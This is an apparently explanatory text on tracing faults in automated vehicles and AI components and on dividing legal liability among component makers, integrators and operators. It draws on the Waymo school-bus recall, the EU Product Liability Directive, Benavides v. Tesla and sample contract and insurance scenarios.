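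Waymo explained the failures in its December 2025 recall report to NHTSA. Its cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then moved again while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. The cars had evidently responded to the bus, so a failure to detect it is an unlikely cause. An older software feature keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, the software sometimes determined that a car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Waymo's remedy prioritized staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way.

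If this account is right, the violations had two decisive causes, the new prediction method and the wrong priorities. The older feature had not produced violations before the prediction method changed, and the new method would not have produced them if the priorities had been right. Each cause has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of one half. CanTest's rule would pick the prediction because it came first, but Waymo described repairing the priorities, so where a company repairs its software is poor evidence of where the error began.

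The form is less informative than Waymo's description. Its cause field is blank, and it lists the software of the entire driving system as the component. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on Waymo cars in freeway construction zones, also leaves the cause blank and lists the entire driving system as the component. A researcher could not use these fields to count how many recalls came from perception.

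The violations continued after the remedy, possibly for other reasons. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January 2026 incidents in Austin. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) attributes one violation to a remote employee in Michigan who misidentified a school bus. Changing the car's priorities might not have prevented that violation, because a person made the perception error.

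In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents occurred after Waymo finished the software update, and that the agency still has to determine their causes. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public.

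Without the total and the dates, it is hard to tell from "most" whether the update helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and the query came almost twelve months after that. If 40 percent of the incidents happened in the first period and 60 percent in the second, the monthly number would have dropped by about three quarters. A fair comparison would also have to account for school holidays and how often the cars met school buses. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but some violations don't lead to citations, including the first known one, on September 22, 2025.

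NHTSA can find out much more than the public. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would allow it to calculate a rate. For each incident, it requested the exact software version, video from at least 30 seconds before the violation until 30 seconds after it, and any video of remote assistance. It also requested the planned and predicted paths alongside the video, with additional views of the car's perception where these didn't explain its behaviour. With these records, investigators could probably tell whether a car had missed the bus, misjudged what it would do, or followed a remote employee's mistaken advice. The request covers Waymo's own tests and simulations but not a working copy of the software. NHTSA would therefore have to rely on Waymo to rerun an incident with one output corrected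 and show what the car would have done.

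## Dividing legal liability between component makers, integrators and operators

Even when it is clear which component failed, the law may make one company pay for another's mistake. Companies can then shift the cost among themselves through contracts and insurance. EU law lets an injured person collect full compensation from any one of the liable companies, while many US states limit what each company owes to its share of the fault.

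### The EU's new rules for defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that companies first market or put into use in the EU from December 9, 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive now expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs in a car or on the supplier's servers, but it does not treat information as one. In the refund agent, the retriever therefore falls under the directive, but the outdated policy it finds does not. The directive doesn't mention model weights, so a court may have to decide whether a published file of weights, without a program to run it, is software or information.

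The maker of the finished product is liable for any defective component that it built in or agreed to. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. The two are *jointly and severally* liable, so the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the integrator's instructions. In the sample contract for the stopped-car detector, the supplier assumed that the detector would be used in dry daylight. If the carmaker let the car drive itself at dusk, the supplier could blame the car's design, and the assumptions written in the contract would be its best evidence. It is less clear how the defence works when a weak detector and a badly designed tracker both contributed.

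A maker can't defend itself against an injured person's claim by showing that it met its contract. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A detector that loses track of a stopped car on 1 in 10,000 approaches may meet its guarantee and still be defective. Warnings alone don't make a defective product safe, and makers have to allow for foreseeable lapses in a user's concentration.

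A maker that can still send updates remains liable for defects those updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. It also can't reduce its liability by blaming an attacker. The European Parliament and Council give the example of someone who exploits a product's cybersecurity weakness. If a printed adversarial patch makes a robot hit someone, the main dispute would be whether the public is entitled to expect a robot that resists such patches.

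The directive covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. A customer whose shopping agent buys the wrong bag, or a company whose refund agent pays too much, therefore has to rely on contracts or other law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand can be liable for injuries but not for lost money. It also notes that JPMorgan makes the client bear the losses from its agent.

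Operators are not liable under the directive merely for running a product. A delivery company that buys robots and uses them carelessly faces claims under national negligence or traffic law. But the company counts as a manufacturer if it builds robots for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's robots without the maker's consent and puts them back into service. Retraining the detector or raising the top speed could be such a modification if it creates a new risk the maker had not foreseen.

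### Proving a defect without the supplier's records

An injured person usually has no access to the logs, but if the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Leaving out a legally required logging function counts as not meeting such a requirement.

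For complex products, a court also presumes a defect or causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult even after disclosure and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

Someone who sues the maker of the finished car needs to show that the car was defective, but not which component failed. That question matters mainly in the later dispute between the carmaker and its suppliers. A claimant who sues a component maker directly needs to connect the harm to that component, although the presumptions can help.

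### Countries that have adopted the rules

EU directives take effect mostly through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. An August survey of all 27 member states by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany has since finished. Its parliament passed the law on October 8, and the government published it on October 27 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). As of December 4, Austria had only a ministry's draft.

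In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive itself against a company. Courts must interpret national law in line with it as far as they can, but an old statute may leave them little room to do so.

National laws also differ. Companies can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, so a supplier there could not avoid liability by arguing that an adversarial weakness was unknown to science. Finland and Sweden also propose to make the presumption for complex products easier to use, which may conflict with the directive.

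### The AI Act's duty on suppliers

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates companies before any harm occurs. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Part of the interface document between supplier and integrator is therefore legally required. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

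The article applies to few of the running examples. Cars fall under separate vehicle-approval law, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly. Ordinary shopping and refund agents are not on the list of high-risk uses, although software that screens job applicants is. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt from the written-agreement requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ability to generate text, speech, images or video is one sign of such a model, so a free open-source encoder that only outputs vectors would probably be exempt.

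As adopted, the EU AI Act's high-risk duties were to apply from August 2, 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Companies should check the current text before relying on either pair of dates. They can put the same information duties in a contract now.

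### Component makers in US law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software on its own is a product. Many states follow the *component parts doctrine*, which the American Law Institute summarised in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* in 1998. Under this doctrine, a component maker is liable only if a defect in the component itself caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

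A federal appeals court applied this reasoning to jaw implants in 1996. DuPont had sold Teflon to Vitek, whose implants broke down in patients. The court ruled for DuPont because Teflon had many safe uses and Vitek had designed the implants. Vitek had gone bankrupt by then, so many patients had no solvent manufacturer to sue.

A supplier that sells the same object detector to everyone resembles DuPont, but one that adjusts the detector for a carmaker's tracker and helps choose the braking threshold has probably taken a substantial part in the integration. This can discourage suppliers from cooperating in ways that make the car safer, because doing so can expose them to more claims. The EU directive avoids this problem because a component maker's liability does not depend on how closely it worked with the integrator.

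### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records that the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no warning and did not brake. The driver, McGee, had pressed the accelerator, and the parties disputed whether this had switched off automatic braking. If another company had supplied the detector, it could have cited these detections to argue that its component worked.

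The claimants criticised how Tesla had designed the system around the detector. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on this kind of road, even though the manual restricted its steering function to highways and limited-access roads. McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving over three months, and he often parked briefly, restarted and turned Autopilot back on. Tesla relied on McGee's admissions that he had not been looking and that it was his job to watch the road. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) explains that the judge let the main design claims go to a jury, and that this was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party rather than the driver.

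On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Exlitem puts the total award at $329 million, of which $200 million was punitive, meaning that it was intended to punish Tesla. Tesla owed only its share of the remaining $129 million, plus the punitive damages:

(0.33 × 129) + 200 ≈ $243 million

If a court applying the EU directive had found the car defective and assessed the same losses, Tesla would have owed the victims all $129 million despite McGee's fault, though it could have tried to recover part of that from McGee. The directive provides only for compensation, so it would not have supported the $200 million in punitive damages.

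In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she found that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

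In July, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Chamber opposes any duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the court based that limit on Tesla's own share of the compensation, the total would drop to about $170 million.

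Tesla has settled other cases, which leaves fewer rulings for component makers to learn from. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla reached a confidential settlement in September 2026 over a crash in California, in which a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire engine and killed the Model S driver. Tesla settled another case in June over the death of a pedestrian.

### When the customer makes the decision

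In *Mobley v. Workday*, the vendor of a scoring tool faces claims over decisions its customers made. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replies that employers decide whom to hire.

In July 2024, a federal judge in California let part of the case continue because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the task of rejecting or advancing applicants, which would make it their agent under discrimination law. In May 2025, the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claims together. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated.

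A scoring tool resembles a perception component when it only gives an employer information. But if the employer automatically rejects everyone below a certain score, the tool in effect makes the decision. Suppliers should therefore find out how customers use their scores, because a statement that the customer decides may not be true in practice. The EU directive excludes discrimination, so it would not help someone in Mobley's position, but anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

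### Add-on driving devices

Comma AI sells a device with cameras that car owners attach to vehicles from other manufacturers. Its software, openpilot, can steer, accelerate and brake through the car's own controls. The device came under investigation in 2026, which does not establish a defect. The usual roles are hard to apply to this kind of device because the carmaker did not choose the added perception component, and the owner who installs it does part of an integrator's work without running the tests an integrator would.

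In 2016 NHTSA asked Comma AI for safety information about an earlier device. The founder, George Hotz, cancelled that product, and the company later published the driving software for free.

Under the EU directive, a carmaker does not consent to an add-on merely because its car has a suitable connection or the carmaker did not forbid the device. An injured person could instead claim compensation from the add-on's maker, as long as the add-on is itself a product. A company that publishes software for free but sells the device that runs it would struggle to argue that the software is non-commercial.

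### Bills that would move liability

US lawmakers have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. A company that deploys a system would take on the developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many claims over errors when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish certain technical information.

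Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. It stalled in committee on March 13, 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again, according to 快科技.

The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims outside product liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist groups disagree about bringing such rules back.

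### One answerable firm, or whoever can prevent the harm

These laws reflect a disagreement about where liability should rest. Supporters of making one firm liable argue that an injured person can identify a robot's maker but not the publisher of its encoder. They also argue that the maker chose the components and can test how they work together. It can buy one insurance policy, which is cheaper than having every supplier insure against the same accident. Suppliers would still have a reason to improve, because the maker can demand guarantees from them or refuse to buy weak components.

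The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach to regulatory duties. Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the carmaker or the developer of the driving software, which is responsible for keeping the vehicle safe and legal while it drives itself. The entity can't pass that duty to the supplier of a detector. Compensation instead follows a 2018 law, under which the vehicle's insurer pays the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, which may include a supplier.

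The legal scholar Guido Calabresi took the opposing view in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. Suppose an encoder's publisher could fix a weakness for €2 million, while 40 robot makers would each have to spend €200,000 to protect their own robots, or €8 million in all. If only the robot makers pay for injuries, the publisher has no financial reason to make the cheaper repair. Holding the publisher liable also gives injured people someone to sue when a robot maker goes bankrupt, as Vitek did.

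The choice would matter less if everyone could bargain easily, as the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960. The robot makers would gain by jointly paying the publisher between €2 million and €8 million for the repair. In practice, they may not know each other, and each has an incentive to wait for the others to pay. They may also not know about the weakness until someone is hurt. The case for making a single firm answerable is therefore strongest where suppliers and integrators have contracts, and weakest for a component that anyone can download.

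### Testing both views on a free encoder

Suppose many robot makers use the same free encoder, and a patch like the one in the shared-encoder experiment makes one of their robots injure a visitor.

EU law mostly places liability on the robot's maker here. The directive does not apply to free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would normally include an encoder from a university. A manufacturer that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects, but the developer is not.

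A company's encoder may not qualify for the open-source exemption, because under the directive a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. Posting software in an open repository is not in itself commercial, but supplying it in exchange for personal data usually is. If a chipmaker gives away an encoder to sell more chips, a court would have to decide whether that is commercial. Januschewsky, who builds his own software tools, suspects that the business context matters more than the lack of a charge. An encoder whose licence forbids some uses might also not be exempt, because open-source software in the directive's sense is free for anyone to use and modify.

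A US court might compare the publisher to DuPont, since an encoder has many uses and the publisher did not help design the robot. The visitor could reply that the encoder itself was defective. In many states, the visitor would then need evidence of a reasonable alternative design, which is hard to find if every comparable encoder has the same weakness.

If only the robot's maker were liable, the visitor would usually be compensated, but the weakness could remain in all the other robots. Making the publisher liable for every injury would expose it to claims from thousands of uses that it never knew about and earned nothing from. It might stop publishing, and robot makers would then lose a component that many outsiders had examined.

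A narrower duty on the publisher seems better than either extreme. The robot's maker would pay the injured person, and the publisher would contribute if it concealed a weakness or promoted the encoder for robots without reasonable tests. The duty has to cover testing because a publisher liable only for known weaknesses could avoid liability by not looking for any. This duty would cost the publisher much less than unlimited liability, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone pays for the €2 million repair. The robot makers or their insurers would still have to arrange that.

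### A claim from injury to final payment

Suppliers and integrators can agree by contract, in advance, on the final division of liability between them. In a hypothetical case, a self-driving car in Germany hits a stopped car, whose driver suffers €2 million in losses. The carmaker bought its detector under the sample contract for stopped cars. Testing shows that the detector lost five stopped cars in 10,000 normal approaches, although the guarantee allowed only one.

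The injured driver claims the full €2 million from the carmaker, which pays. (A motor insurer may pay first and then take over the driver's claim.) The carmaker then seeks reimbursement from the supplier. The directive gives the carmaker a right of recourse, which lets it recover money from other liable companies, but each company's share depends on national law.

Their contract contains an *indemnity*, a promise by one company to reimburse another for a loss. The supplier agreed to cover 60 percent of any claim that results from a broken guarantee, here €1.2 million. The carmaker bears the rest because its tracker and brakes were supposed to cope with some misses. But a *liability cap* in the contract limits the supplier's share to €1 million, so each company pays €1 million. If the supplier's insurance has a €100,000 deductible, its insurer pays €900,000 of the supplier's share.

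Small changes in the facts give very different results:

| Situation | Injured driver receives | Carmaker bears | Supplier and its insurer bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | €2 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| The car was defective, but the detector kept its guarantee | €2 million | €2 million | Nothing |
| The supplier was a small software firm and the carmaker had waived recourse | €2 million | €2 million | Nothing |
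| The carmaker is bankrupt and uninsured | €2 million, from the supplier | Nothing | €2 million |
| The carmaker is bankrupt and uninsured, and only the car's design was at fault | Nothing from either company | Nothing | Nothing |

The waiver in the third row is legal under the directive only if the supplier was a small or very small company when it first marketed the software. The waiver prevents one claim from ruining a small firm, but the injured driver can still sue that firm directly.

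In the fourth row, the cap binds the two companies but not the injured driver, because no contract can limit what a company owes an injured person under the directive. The supplier could claim part of the money back from the carmaker, but might recover little in the bankruptcy. A supplier that relies on a €1 million cap therefore needs to insure against larger claims or check that its customers can pay.

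Liability caps are common because a cheap component can cause an expensive accident. If the supplier sells 10,000 detectors at €50 each, its revenue is €500,000, a quarter of this claim. The carmaker might accept a low cap for ordinary errors but insist on an exception if the supplier concealed a known weakness. It should also ask for proof of insurance, because an uninsured supplier may be unable to pay the indemnity.

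### What insurance can cover

A company may have separate policies for injuries, cyberattacks and professional errors. An injury caused by a misread patch might not be covered if the injury policy excludes attacks and the cyber policy excludes injuries. Reed Smith advises companies to check how their policies fit together and whether they cover software, lost data and psychological injury. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German insurance brokers, warns that the new law can create gaps in existing business policies.

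Shared components cause another problem for insurers, because one weakness can lead to many claims at once. Suppose 10,000 robots each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone in a year. The insurer expects an average of one claim a year, and if accidents are independent, it would get more than five only about once in 1,700 years. If instead a weakness in the robots' shared encoder has a 1 in 100 chance each year of injuring 100 people, the average is still one claim a year, but the insurer needs enough money to pay 100 claims at once. It might charge more, limit the total it pays, or ask robot makers which encoder they use.

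### Mobileye, Tesla and the meaning of intended use

Contracts also have to state what the component is for. Mobileye supplied the camera-based vision system in early versions of Tesla's Autopilot. On May 7, 2016, in Florida, a Model S using Autopilot hit a lorry trailer crossing its path, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. Mobileye responded that emergency braking systems of that generation could avoid hitting a vehicle from behind but were not designed for vehicles crossing from the side. It planned to add that ability in 2018.

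Mobileye and Tesla announced in July that their partnership would end, and in September they argued publicly about why. Mobileye said it had warned Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, in 2015 against letting drivers take their hands off the wheel. It said Musk had agreed that Autopilot would require hands on the wheel, but that Tesla then released it without that restriction. Tesla rejected this account, saying that Mobileye had ended the partnership because Tesla was developing its own vision system, and that Mobileye's talk of safety was a pretext.

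Mobileye and Tesla disagreed about whether the component could recognise a crossing trailer and whether drivers could take their hands off the wheel. Mobileye knew the most about the first point, which concerned the component's performance, and Tesla controlled the second, which concerned the car's design. Describing the intended use as "for driver assistance" would be too vague to settle either point. A useful contract would list the types of collision the component can help prevent, specify how long drivers may keep their hands off the wheel, and require the carmaker to report any change before releasing it.

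The supplier also needs a remedy if the carmaker goes beyond those limits, such as the right to withhold updates or end the contract. Withholding a safety update could endanger people who already own the car, so ending future sales is usually the safer remedy. The supplier would want to keep its written objections because, under the new directive, it would have to prove that the car's design caused the defect to use the design defence against an injured person.
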